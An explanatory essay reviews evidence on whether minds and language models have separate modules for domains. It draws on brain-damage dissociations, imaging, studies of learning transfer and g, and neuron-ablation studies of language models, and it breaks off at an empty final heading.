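Evidence from brain damage in early childhood also supports Karmiloff-Smith's view. Language relies mainly on the left hemisphere in most people. But *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape* (Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev, 2024) reports that a child who has a stroke there can develop a language network on the right instead, with no discernible effect on behaviour. Reading is even clearer evidence that learning can produce specialised machinery. People invented writing only about 5,000 years ago, too recently for natural selection to have built a module for it, yet brain damage in adults can impair particular aspects of reading.

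### How a double dissociation supports separate modules

A single dissociation occurs when brain damage leaves someone able to do one task but not another. It doesn't show that the two tasks use different machinery. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of a person with an injured knee who can walk but not run. Both activities need the knee, but running demands more of it.

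To rule out this explanation, researchers look for someone with the reverse problem. If a second injury spares running but prevents walking, running cannot simply be the more demanding of the two. Researchers usually infer from such a double dissociation that each task relies on something the other doesn't, and that each injury damaged one of these things.

Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* describes two patients with opposite reading problems. KT could read every regular word and every made-up word in a test, but only 47% of irregular words, which break the usual rules of pronunciation (like "pint"). WB could read 90% of real words, but not even the simplest made-up ones. Many psychologists infer that reading uses two routes, one that applies rules of pronunciation and one that looks up whole words. On this account, KT had lost most of the lookup route, while WB had lost the rules.

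A double dissociation can appear even when two tasks depend on the same mental resource, if performance on each declines at a different rate as the resource shrinks. For example, a patient with mild damage might score 90% on task 1 and 60% on task 2, while a patient with severe damage scores 20% and 40%. Each patient does better on a different task, but the first outscores the second on both, which suggests that one resource could explain the pattern. A double dissociation is more convincing evidence of separate resources when each patient outscores the other on one task.

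### Double dissociations without matching modules

Two other patients meet this stricter condition. CAV read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while PW read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones. In 1995 the psychologist David Plaut produced the same kind of double dissociation by damaging a neural network that had no separate modules for abstract and concrete words, so the patients' scores aren't enough to show that the brain has such modules.

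According to Bullinaria, the network had learned to read 40 words. Its 32 letter units passed signals through 10 hidden units to 98 units for features of a word's meaning. Another 10 "clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning units and corrected errors in their pattern. Concrete words had more features than abstract ones. Deleting connections between the letter units and the hidden units mainly impaired the reading of abstract words, while deleting connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired the reading of concrete words.

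This happened because concrete words have more features than abstract words, which gave the clean-up units more information to use. The network therefore came to rely more on those units for concrete words and more on the direct path from the letters for abstract words. Both parts of the network helped to read both types of word, so it would have been wrong to infer a module for concrete words from the effects of the damage.

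Random damage to a single place in Plaut's network could also produce either pattern. Malharin and colleagues tested this in a simpler network with no hidden units, which had learned 80 words. They trained 10 versions, made 10 copies of each, and deleted between 10% and 80% of the connections, giving 100 simulated patients at each level of damage. When they damaged the connections from letters to meanings, most networks did worse on abstract words, but at every level some did worse on concrete words. Damage to the connections among the meaning units nearly always had a larger effect on concrete words.

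A researcher who published only the most striking cases from the first experiment would report a double dissociation, even though all the damage was to a single set of connections. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (2000) use a similar model to argue that such cases may be the two tails of a bell curve. Human patients vary too, and researchers are most likely to write about those with unusually selective impairments.

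Bullinaria suspects that many of these results occur only because the networks are small. If a network has few units, losing one can have a large and arbitrary effect, so each unit acts almost like a module. In his simulations with Nick Chater, apparent double dissociations turned into single ones as the networks grew, in which irregular items tended to fail before regular ones. He estimates that a realistic model needs tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the minimum for the task. The network of Malharin and colleagues may have this weakness, because each word activates at most four letter units, so losing one connection can matter a great deal.

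Bullinaria accepts Plaut's main result, in which damage at two different places had opposite effects, and says the two researchers disagree only about whether to call those places modules. The places did somewhat different jobs, but neither job was "reading concrete words" or "reading abstract words". A double dissociation is therefore good evidence that two abilities depend on the brain in different ways, but weaker evidence that each has its own part of the brain. Chater concludes that double dissociation is not a generally reliable way to reveal the structure of the mind, and that researchers must judge each case alongside other evidence.

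### Brain networks for language and reasoning

Brain imaging is one source of such evidence. Fedorenko and colleagues find a person's language areas with functional MRI, which measures changes in blood flow and oxygen that accompany brain activity. The person reads or hears sentences and then sequences of made-up words. The researchers classify areas that respond more strongly to the sentences as language areas. The exact position of these areas differs between people, so averaging many brains can blur them with neighbouring areas. Maps from 806 people nevertheless show the same broad pattern, with language areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left.

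Fedorenko and colleagues report that the brain's language areas respond at least twice as strongly to language as to anything else tested, including music, faces and arithmetic. These areas show little or no response when people solve logic puzzles or read computer code. A different set of areas, the multiple-demand network, responds during many kinds of demanding task but hardly at all when people understand sentences. A third network responds when people reason about what others think. This is somewhat at odds with Fodor's view, since he expected general reasoning to have no such divisions in the brain.

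The language network isn't a module in Fodor's full sense either. It is selective for language, but that doesn't show it is encapsulated, since general knowledge still influences how people interpret sentences. Its boundaries also differ from the ones linguists draw. Every part of it seems to process both grammar and word meanings, while other networks track how a story fits together.

In *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain*, Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025) reject this picture. They call the method circular because it selects areas that respond to language and then finds that those areas respond to language. They also argue that averaging exaggerates how selective the areas are, and that everyday language involves gestures and social context and uses much of the brain. Fedorenko (2025) agrees that many areas outside the network contribute to language, but replies that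 areas within it respond only to language, even when researchers examine very small pieces of brain tissue.

The charge of circularity seems too strong. Choosing brain areas by comparing their responses to sentences and made-up words does not guarantee that those areas will respond weakly to arithmetic, and Fedorenko and colleagues used separate data to find the areas and to measure their responses. However, they dropped one area from the network after finding that it responded strongly to meaningful things other than language. This may have been reasonable, but it makes the remaining network more selective partly by definition.

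Newer results suggest that the language network is larger than usually mapped. In a study of 772 people, Agata Wolna and colleagues used a less strict statistical threshold and found 17 more areas that respond to language, as MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reported in July 2026. These areas are scattered across the brain but make up only about 5% of its volume, so most of the brain still isn't specialised for language. Five are in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement, and three of those five also respond to some tasks without language. Fedorenko suggests that they may combine information from different systems.

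### What people with aphasia can still do

Imaging shows which brain areas are active during a task, but researchers have to study brain damage to learn which ones the task needs. Varley and colleagues tested three men who had lost most of their grammar but could still subtract. The men also solved 19, 16 and 20 of 20 addition problems, and 19, 11 and 16 of 20 division problems. They worked through multiplication tables for 13, 15 and 18, which people rarely learn by heart, and got at least 32 of 36 answers right.

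They did not seem to calculate in words. One man, a former university professor, wrote the correct number word for a quantity only 14% of the time but always wrote the correct digits. The study also gives reason for caution about brain imaging. Earlier scans had linked multiplication to a region called the angular gyrus, but the two men with extensive damage there multiplied better than the one whose angular gyrus was intact.

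Three men lost language but kept arithmetic. This is only half of a double dissociation, since grammar might just be more demanding than arithmetic. In 1991, Cipolotti, Butterworth and Denes described the reverse case, an Italian woman who could no longer deal with numbers above four after a stroke, although her language was largely intact. Fedorenko and colleagues cite other patients whose damage was mostly limited to the language areas and who could still reason, appreciate music and understand what other people were thinking.

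In many patients, language and number skills decline together. *Numerical Cognition in Neurodegenerative Disorders*, a systematic review, describes a study of 14 people with a progressive form of aphasia. Calculation was their most impaired number skill, and their overall difficulty with numbers remained after the researchers adjusted for language. Strokes and degenerative diseases often damage neighbouring brain areas at the same time, so such cases do not show that the two abilities share mechanisms. The rarer patients who lose only one ability are more informative. Together with the imaging evidence, these cases are strong evidence that adults use largely different mechanisms for language and calculation.

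### Kinds of processing and bodies of knowledge

Evidence that the brain has specialised systems for kinds of processing, such as language, calculation and face recognition, does not show that it keeps bodies of knowledge, such as chemistry and law, separate. The closest evidence for that comes from patients who lose much of their knowledge of living things but less of their knowledge of tools, or the reverse. Some psychologists explain this by proposing a separate system for each category. Tyler and colleagues proposed in 2000 that random damage to a single system could have the same effect, because the features of living things overlap more than those of tools and occur together in different ways. Plaut's network makes such an explanation plausible. Even if the categories do have separate systems, that would be weak evidence about subjects that a minority of people study as adults, because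 everyone learns about animals and tools in early childhood.

A chemist and a lawyer both use the language network to read, and probably both use the multiple-demand network when a problem is difficult. Sharing these networks does not make chemistry and law a single domain, since the chemist may know no law. A single subject can also require several kinds of processing. A chemistry student has to read explanations, balance equations and picture molecules in three dimensions, but the ideas she learns may still connect mainly with each other.

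## When people learn one subject, how much carries over to others?

The most direct way to test whether two subjects are separate for a learner is to teach her one and see whether she improves at the other. Psychologists call this effect transfer. In *Cognitive Training*, Gobet and Sala (2022) illustrate near transfer, which is between closely related subjects, with studying algebra to improve in geometry, and far transfer with studying algebra to improve in Chinese. If far transfer were common, an expert in one field would tend to be good at others too, however specialised the parts of her brain were.

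### Practice and shared elements

Around 1900, schools claimed that their exercises improved pupils' general powers of attention and accuracy. In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901), Thorndike and Woodworth tested this claim by training people on one task and measuring their performance on similar tasks before and after the training.

In one experiment, six people estimated the areas of pieces of paper in various shapes. They then practised on rectangles of 10 to 100 square centimetres, checking the true area after each guess. By the end of practice, their average errors on these rectangles were between 0.4 and 4 square centimetres. On triangles, circles and other shapes of similar size, their average errors afterwards were between 5 and 21 square centimetres, and two of the six did worse than before they practised. Part of this gap arose because the final test gave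 no feedback, which also made people less accurate on rectangles. But five of the six improved more on rectangles than on other shapes. The exception had learned to correct for a habit of guessing too low, which helps with any shape.

In another experiment, people practised marking certain kinds of words on a printed page. One participant spent about 250 minutes marking English verbs, which cut their time on a test passage from 617 to 431 seconds and halved their errors. On other parts of speech, the same person's time fell only from about 43 minutes to 41, and errors rose from 15 to 50. Five others practised marking words that contained both *e* and *s*. Their accuracy on other pairs of letters improved most for *s* with *p* and *e* with *r*, which each include a practised letter.

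Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice probably spreads from one task to another only where the two share "identical elements", such as a habit of eye movement or a remembered standard of size. They had few participants and described their experiments as rough. The theory is also hard to test by itself, because once transfer has occurred, one can usually find something the two tasks share.

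They also pointed out that training might help people learn a new task faster even if it doesn't improve their initial performance. This matters for domain distance, which concerns how much extra learning someone needs. A trained chemist may know no more law than anyone else on her first day at law school, but may still need less time to learn it. Most studies of transfer test people soon after training and would miss this benefit.

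### What a chess master remembers

Research on chess gives a clearer idea of what the elements of a skill might be. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had found that masters could look at a position for five seconds and then reconstruct it almost perfectly. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon repeated his experiment with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. In positions of 24 to 26 pieces from the middle of real games, the master placed about 16 correctly on the first attempt, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four.

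They then showed the players boards on which the same pieces stood on random squares. The master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. The master therefore did not have a better memory in general. Chase and Simon proposed that he recognised familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks. Someone who can hold only about five items in mind can still remember 20 or more pieces if each item is a group of four or five.

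That result came from only one master, and later research qualified it. In 1996, Simon and Fernand Gobet combined the results of many such experiments and found that experts keep a slight but reliable advantage even on random boards, as the Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* explains. This is probably because a few familiar groups occur by chance when the pieces are shuffled. The advantage is still far smaller than on real positions, so most of what a master has learned is chess patterns, and there is little reason to expect knowledge of them to help with anything else.

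### Chess, music and memory training

Many parents and teachers hope that chess helps with other things. Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher on tests of cognitive ability than people who don't play, and skilled musicians also tend to score well. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, Sala and Gobet (2017) examined whether training causes these higher scores. They combined studies in which some children learned chess or music, or practised tasks that use working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it). The studies compared these children with a control group on tests of general abilities and school subjects.

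A passive control group carries on as usual, while an active one does some other new activity. The difference matters because children may do better just from the excitement of a new activity or from expecting to improve. The results below are in standard deviations, so an effect of 0.34 would move a child from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd.

| Training | All studies | Passive control group | Active control group |
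|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.34 | Nearly all studies | 0.10 (one study) |
| Music | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

Most of the apparent benefit of music and memory training for less related skills disappears when the children in the comparison group also do something new. Near transfer, which is improvement on similar tasks, is much more robust. Working memory training improved performance on other memory tasks by 0.44 standard deviations compared with control groups that did another activity and 0.46 compared with those that did not.

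Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, later combined 14 meta-analyses covering 21,968 people. The analysis included adults as well as studies of video games. Far transfer initially averaged 0.12 standard deviations, but fell to zero when they used only active control groups and corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results. After allowing for chance, they found nearly identical effects across the different kinds of training, so there was no sign that one kind worked and the others lowered the average.

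Researchers dispute the result for music. In a 2020 meta-analysis, *Cognitive and academic benefits of music training with children*, Sala and Gobet again found effects close to zero in the better-designed studies. *Near and far transfer: Is music special?* reanalyses the same data and finds a significant effect. It objects that Sala and Gobet excluded near transfer for the children who learned music but counted it for the active control groups, which would make music look less useful. This objection does not affect the results for memory training or video games.

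These studies are strong evidence against the idea that a demanding hobby makes people better at thinking in general. They are much weaker evidence about transfer between related academic subjects, because chess and reading have less in common than physics and chemistry do.

### Market arithmetic and school arithmetic

Skills can also transfer poorly within what a school would regard as a single subject. Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi and 471 schoolchildren with no experience of selling (*Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, *Nature*, 2025). Researchers posing as customers bought odd quantities from the working children. For example, a customer might ask for 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees a kilogram, then pay the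 37-rupee total with a 200-rupee note. The working children nearly always got the answer right by their second try, usually in their heads.

| Task | Working children | Schoolchildren |
|---|---|---|
| Sales in Delhi (a pretend market for the schoolchildren) | 96–99% | 51–69% |
| Written division of a three-digit number | 15% | 56% |
| Spoken subtraction and division without a story | 45% | 59% |
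| A story about a boy shopping, on the first try and without paper | 36% | 1% |

The schoolchildren in the first row could use pen and paper and had no time limit. In a later experiment that removed both advantages, only 10% of them gave the correct change.

Banerjee and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. Paying the working children for correct answers made no measurable difference. Encouraging them or starting with market problems lowered their stress but did not improve their subtraction. A more likely reason is that the two groups had learned different methods. The working children often broke a problem into easier parts, for example working out 11 × 43 as 10 × 43 plus 43. Many schoolchildren wrote 24 × 8 as a column of eight 24s. When given abstract problems, many of the working children switched to written methods they had learned at school but had not mastered.

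The paper's title overstates its results. With pen and paper and no time limit, the schoolchildren in Delhi solved 96% of a set of imaginary market problems, compared with 76% for the working children. The schoolchildren's knowledge did carry over, but they often failed when they had to act as sellers or work quickly. The study also did not assign children at random to work or school, and the schoolchildren in Delhi were on average a full grade ahead of the working children.

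The working children's accuracy also declined gradually as problems became less familiar. They were right 96% of the time about goods they sold at their usual price, and 88% when the price was new. Accuracy fell to 69% when the problem included a second item at a different price, and to 61% when it also involved unfamiliar units, such as a price per piece instead of per kilogram. Some of the decline comes from the later problems being harder, but it still suggests that even arithmetic carries over to new problems less fully than it seems to someone who has mastered it.

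### What a year of school does

The best evidence that learning can have broad effects comes from studies of schooling. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 142 estimates from 42 datasets covering more than 600,000 people. People who stay in school longer tend to have higher IQs, but this could be because more able students choose to stay. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob therefore used only studies that try to remove this effect in one of three ways.

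Some studies compare people who had similar test scores when they were young but went on to get different amounts of education. These find a gain of 1.2 IQ points per extra year, on a scale where the standard deviation is 15. Others look at laws that raised the school leaving age, and find a gain of 2.1 points per year. A third group compares children born a few days apart who can start school a year apart because their birthdays fall on either side of a cutoff date. These studies find a gain of 5.2 points per year.

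The largest estimate comes from children aged about ten, and nearly half of the tests covered things that schools teach directly, such as reading and arithmetic. The gain on the other tests was 3.8 points. Nobody had checked whether these gains last into adulthood, but the studies of school-leaving-age laws found effects even in people aged about 70. The smallest estimate may be too high, because the early test may measure ability imperfectly. People with equal scores could then still differ in ability, and the more able ones may stay in education longer. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* argues on these grounds that the benefit of higher education is smaller than it appears.

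It is hard to tell whether schooling raises general ability or a collection of particular skills. If it raises general ability, scores should improve on every test, with the largest gains on the tests that depend most on general ability. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not check for this pattern because nearly all of the studies they analyzed reported scores on individual tests.

Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, had more suitable data on 1,091 people in Scotland, most of whom had taken an intelligence test at age 11. At about 70, they took ten tests of memory, reasoning, speed and other abilities. The researchers compared a statistical model in which education affects all the tests through general ability with one in which it affects particular tests directly. The second model fitted better, and it linked education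 to seven of the tests but not to the three that asked people to repeat or rearrange short sequences. But the first model also fitted well, so this is only moderate evidence against an effect on general ability.

Research on children gives more reason to think the effects are broad. *Schooling substantially improves intelligence* (Judd, Sauce and Klingberg, 2022) studied 6,567 children aged 9 to 11 and found that schooling improved their working memory, acquired knowledge and ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Schooling might have raised the children's general ability, or it might have given them practice at all three.

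These results don't contradict the meta-analyses of far transfer, because schooling is on a much larger scale than memory training. A year of school involves hundreds of hours of practice in skills such as reading, calculation and following instructions. Many of these skills help on a wide range of tests. In Thorndike and Woodworth's terms, they are elements that many tasks share.

### Why scores on different tests correlate

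Although far transfer is rare, people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman reported this in 1904, and *The Genetic Specificity of Cognitive Tests After Controlling for General Cognitive Ability* (Procopio, Keser and colleagues, 2025) describes it as one of the most consistently replicated findings in psychology. In the Scottish data, all ten tests correlated positively with one another, with correlations from 0.16 to 0.62.

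Spearman proposed that each score depends on a general factor, *g*, and on something specific to that test:

score on test i = λᵢ g + sᵢ

Here λᵢ is the test's loading, which measures how strongly the score depends on *g*. If scores and *g* are in standard units and the specific parts are independent, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. For example, tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 have a correlation of 0.48. In the Scottish data, a single factor accounts for about 43% of the variation in the ten scores. This factor only summarizes the correlations, and psychologists disagree about what causes them.

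Spearman thought that all mental work draws on a common resource, which he compared to energy. Later psychologists have suggested that this resource is the speed of the brain or the capacity of working memory. On this view, people with more of it do better at all kinds of mental work.

**Many overlapping elements.** Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that no such resource is necessary. Suppose the mind contains 100 small elements, whose strengths vary independently from person to person, and each test uses 50 of them. If two tests share 25 elements, their correlation is 25/50, or 0.5. More generally, if one test uses a random fraction p of the elements and another uses a random fraction q, their correlation will be about √(pq). Spearman's formula gives the same value for loadings of √p and √q, so we cannot tell from the correlations alone which theory is right.

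**Abilities that help each other grow.** Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006 that abilities start out independent and become correlated during development. A child with a large vocabulary learns more from explanations of arithmetic, for instance, and a child who reasons well can work out the meanings of more words. In a simplified version of their model with two abilities, x and y, each child ends up at

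x = a + m y

y = b + m x

where a and b are the levels the child would reach without any help from the other ability, and m is the strength of that help. Suppose that a and b are independent and vary equally from child to child. The correlation between x and y is then 2m/(1 + m²), so if m is 0.2, the correlation is about 0.38.

### How abilities can correlate without transfer

Imagine four people whose scores in chess and vocabulary each consist of a shared part and a part specific to that skill. A chess course then adds 20 points to everyone's chess-specific part.

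| Person | Shared part | Chess-specific part | Vocabulary-specific part | Chess score | Vocabulary score | Chess after the course | Vocabulary after the course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30 | 20 | 10 | 50 | 40 | 70 | 40 |
| Ben | 40 | 0 | 30 | 40 | 70 | 60 | 70 |
| Chloe | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| Dev | 60 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 80 | 100 | 80 |

The correlation between chess and vocabulary scores is 0.53 before the course. Everyone then gains 20 points in chess and none in vocabulary, and the correlation is still 0.53. If the course had added 20 points to the shared part, both scores would have risen by 20 and the correlation would still have been 0.53. The correlation reflects how people differ from each other, so we can't use it to predict which part a course will change. The same is true of correlations calculated from the scores of different AI models.

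The example also shows why chess players might score well on other tests. Suppose Chloe and Dev, who have the largest shared parts, join a chess club and the others don't. Before the first lesson, the average vocabulary score is already 65 in the club and 55 outside it.

Thorndike and Woodworth had already recognised that a correlation need not come from transfer. Their further claim, that the absence of a correlation rules out transfer, is too strong. If everyone took the same course and it helped everyone equally with a second skill, the benefit would not show up in the correlation.

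All three explanations of the general factor can be reconciled with weak far transfer, but each needs a further assumption. On Spearman's view, the shared resource must be hard to increase. On Thomson's, practice must mostly strengthen elements that few other tasks use, such as a chess player's memory for groups of pieces. Otherwise, if two tests shared half their elements, about half of any improvement on one would carry over to the other.

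The theory of van der Maas and colleagues predicts some transfer. In the two-ability model, a lasting gain of 10 points in one ability eventually adds 2 points to the other. But this benefit builds up over years of further learning, so an experiment that tests children after a few weeks of training could easily miss it. Evidence that far transfer remains close to zero many years after a large and lasting gain would count against this theory, but not against Thomson's if the gain was in elements specific to the trained skill.

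## Do language models use different parts for different domains?

Researchers can record every neuron in a language model and disable any of them (ablation), whereas those who study the brain have to wait for injuries. Two studies from August 2026 used these methods and reached seemingly conflicting conclusions. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reports that models use largely different neurons for language and for three kinds of reasoning. *Decodable but Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) found no neurons dedicated to academic subjects.

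### Language and three kinds of reasoning

Han and colleagues gave 46 tasks to six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Eight tasks tested language, mainly grammar, and 20 tested formal reasoning, such as arithmetic, logic and predicting the output of computer code. Nine tested reasoning about physical objects, and nine tested reasoning about people. Each of the four domains corresponds to a network in the human brain.

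Every task consists of minimal pairs, each made up of two nearly identical prompts with different correct answers. One pair is "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". In another, the question is how Ali feels after winning a competition in one prompt and losing it in the other. Because the rest of the prompt stays the same, any difference in the model's activity must come from the detail that changes the answer.

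To find the neurons that matter for a task, Han and colleagues used attribution patching, which gives each neuron i a score:

attributionᵢ = (zᵢ original − zᵢ alternative) × ∂L/∂zᵢ

Here zᵢ is the neuron's activation, or output, on each of the two prompts. L measures how strongly the model favours the original prompt's answer over the alternative one, and ∂L/∂zᵢ is how fast L rises as the neuron's activation rises. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on the original prompt and 1 on the alternative, and L rises by 0.2 per unit of activation. The neuron's score is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4, which estimates how far L would fall if the neuron took its alternative value. A neuron whose activation differs between the prompts but has no effect on the answer scores zero. The estimate assumes that L changes linearly with the activation, so it is only approximate, but it avoids testing more than a million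 neurons one at a time.

For each task, Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% of neurons. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. It averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. If each task has 2,000 neurons, two tasks share about 460 of them when they are in the same domain and about 120 when they are not. Two random sets of that size would share only about two, so even tasks from different domains overlap far more than chance would predict.

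They then tested whether the neurons for one task affected performance on another. While the model worked on the second task, they replaced these neurons' activations with those from the alternative prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5 points when they weren't. The table shows the results for each domain's neurons.

| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost on tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost on tasks in other domains |
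|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Language is the most separate of the four domains. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference between the two losses could be due to chance.

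These losses overstate how much the models need the neurons, because the alternative activations are evidence for the wrong answer. In one model, Han and colleagues also set the activations to zero. Accuracy then fell by 6.2 points instead of 32.9 for formal reasoning, and by 3.7 instead of 14.9 for physical reasoning. Losses in other domains were even smaller, so the pattern held, but the model kept most of its accuracy without its most specialised neurons.

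### Are the four domains real?

Tasks in the same domain tend to use similar words, which might explain why they share neurons. To test this, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model that could do most of the language tasks but failed the reasoning ones. The pattern was much weaker there, and it almost disappeared when they left out the language tasks. Similar wording is therefore not enough to produce the pattern.

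However, this doesn't show that the ability to reason produces it. GPT-2 is nearly 200 times smaller than the smallest of the six main models, and it usually favoured the same answer for both prompts in a pair, so attribution patching could find little. The researchers also compared the overlap between tasks with the similarity of their prompts. Tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons than this similarity predicted, but the extra overlap was much smaller when the researchers measured the meaning of whole sentences than when they counted words.

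The comparison with the brain is less certain than the grouping of tasks in the models. Han and colleagues acknowledge that many of the 46 tasks have never been tested in brain studies, so they hypothesized which brain networks those tasks belong to. They also found that a clustering program with no information about the domains sorted the tasks into largely the same four groups. This supports the claim that models treat the groups differently, but not the claim that the brain divides the tasks the same way.

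Other studies suggest that the boundaries depend on which tasks and parts researchers choose. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) looked for circuits, the sets of connected components that carry out a task. The circuits for five tasks on the forms and rules of language did not overlap especially strongly with each other, which counts against a single language network. But these circuits were better at each other's tasks than at tasks that required using language to reason or recall facts.

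*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) used ablation in 20 models and found that reasoning about other people's thoughts shares some units with pragmatics, working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Han and colleagues had no pragmatics tasks in their language group. Including some might have made language and social reasoning look less separate.

### Academic subjects and languages

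Armstrong and colleagues studied three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They first compared four broad subjects: quantitative subjects, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. They then compared English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. For each neuron, they calculated

share for domain d = M_d / (M₁ + M₂ + M₃ + M₄)

where M_d is the average size of the neuron's activation on text from domain d. A neuron with no preference has a share of 25% for each domain. If its average activation is 6 on Chinese, 2 on Spanish and 1 each on English and code, its share for Chinese is 60%. Armstrong and colleagues used 60% as the threshold for a strong preference.

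None of the 939,008 neurons in the three models passed this threshold for any subject, and at least 99% had no share above 39%. Between 0.65% and 1.14% of each model's neurons passed it for languages and code.

Even so, a simple classifier could identify the subject of a question from the model's activations with more than 85% accuracy. This is possible because a pattern across neurons can indicate the subject even if no single neuron responds much more strongly to one subject than to others. Suppose that two neurons have activations of 5 and 6 on biology questions, and 6 and 5 on law questions. Neither subject accounts for more than 55% of either neuron's total activation, but comparing the two neurons always identifies the subject. Similarly, *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that patterns of joint activity could distinguish ten academic subjects, although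 the patterns for mathematics, physics and engineering had correlations above 0.98.

Armstrong and colleagues then disabled the 2% of neurons with the highest share for each domain and compared the damage with the effect of disabling the same number of random neurons. For languages and code, nearly all the damage was in the targeted domain. In the 7-billion-parameter model, disabling the Chinese neurons divided the probability the model gave to the correct next piece of Chinese text by about 5,000 on average, but hardly affected English.

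Disabling the neurons for a subject lowered accuracy by 12 to 18 points on that subject and by 3 to 8 points on the others, depending on the model. The targeted subject lost up to 2.4 times as much as the others, which suggests at least weak specialisation, although Armstrong and colleagues describe the damage as flat. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) also suggests specialisation. It found that the neurons that best predict when a model will make something up differ between fields of knowledge, perhaps because the model stores each field's facts in different places.

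The neurons for code also mattered for mathematics. Disabling them lowered scores on school mathematics problems by 16 to 24 points more than disabling random neurons did, even though the problems were in English. Han and colleagues also found that arithmetic and code tasks share many neurons. This overlap may mean that code and mathematics need the same kind of reasoning, or only that both are full of digits and operators.

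The test had only 150 problems, so chance could shift a score by several points. In one model, disabling random neurons raised the score by 5 points. The effect of disabling the code neurons is too large and consistent for chance to explain, but smaller effects are less certain, such as the 10-point drop in one model after Armstrong and colleagues disabled its Chinese neurons.

### Can both studies be right?

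One possible explanation is that models specialise in kinds of reasoning but not in academic subjects. A biomedical question may require reading, recall, arithmetic and reasoning about physical causes, so a model could answer it using parts that it also uses for other subjects. Armstrong and colleagues provide a partial test, because they applied the same method to subjects and languages and got opposite results. But neither study compared academic subjects with kinds of reasoning in the same model, so this explanation is still a conjecture.

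The studies also chose neurons differently. Han and colleagues chose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, and Armstrong and colleagues by how active the neurons were. A neuron that is equally active on every subject might affect the answer only in chemistry, and choosing by activity would miss it. Armstrong and colleagues accept that methods like attribution patching might find neurons that theirs missed, but they didn't try one.

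There is better evidence that the number of neurons altered matters. Armstrong and colleagues disabled 2% of neurons, while Han and colleagues altered 0.1% in their main experiment. Han and colleagues also varied this percentage in one model. Altering the top 0.1% of neurons did 9 times as much damage within a domain as elsewhere, but altering the top 5% did only 2.6 times as much. That is close to the ratio of 2.4 that Armstrong and colleagues treat as a negative result. The two studies ablated neurons too differently for an exact comparison, but their findings may conflict less than their titles suggest.

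Model size might also explain the difference, since the smallest model in the first study is more than three times as large as the largest in the second. Among the six larger models, specialisation did not rise steadily with size. The ratio of overlap within domains to overlap between them was 3.5 for the smallest model, 5.9 for one with 32 billion parameters and 4.3 for the largest. Armstrong and colleagues found that disabling language neurons did more damage in larger models, but their three models also came from different developers. Neither study tested academic subjects in a large model.

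### Modules without preset labels

Both studies started with domains that people had named. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, instead used an algorithm to look for groups of related neurons and prompts. They recorded how active each neuron was on a wide range of prompts, in models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The algorithm sorted the neurons and the prompts into the same number of groups and paired each group of neurons with a group of prompts. It then moved neurons and prompts between groups to maximize activity within the pairs, while keeping the group sizes from becoming too unequal.

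The groups matched familiar skills, including programming, mathematics and writing. With 20 groups instead of 10, programming split into narrower groups such as debugging and systems programming, and writing split into creative, formal and professional writing. Similarly, a field in Rosvall and Bergstrom's map of science can contain several smaller ones.

The method is likely to exaggerate how separate the modules are. The researchers choose the number of groups in advance, and the algorithm must put every neuron in exactly one. It would divide a model into 10 groups even if the model had no natural divisions. The groups also show only which neurons are active together, not that the model needs one group for programming and another for writing.

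These results are compatible with those of Armstrong and colleagues, even though one model appears in both studies. Yu and colleagues rescaled each neuron's activity to its own usual level, so a neuron that is slightly but reliably more active on mathematics can join the mathematics group, though it would fall far below a 60% share. Many weak preferences can therefore form recognisable groups in a model with no strongly dedicated neurons.

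### What do "experts" specialise in?

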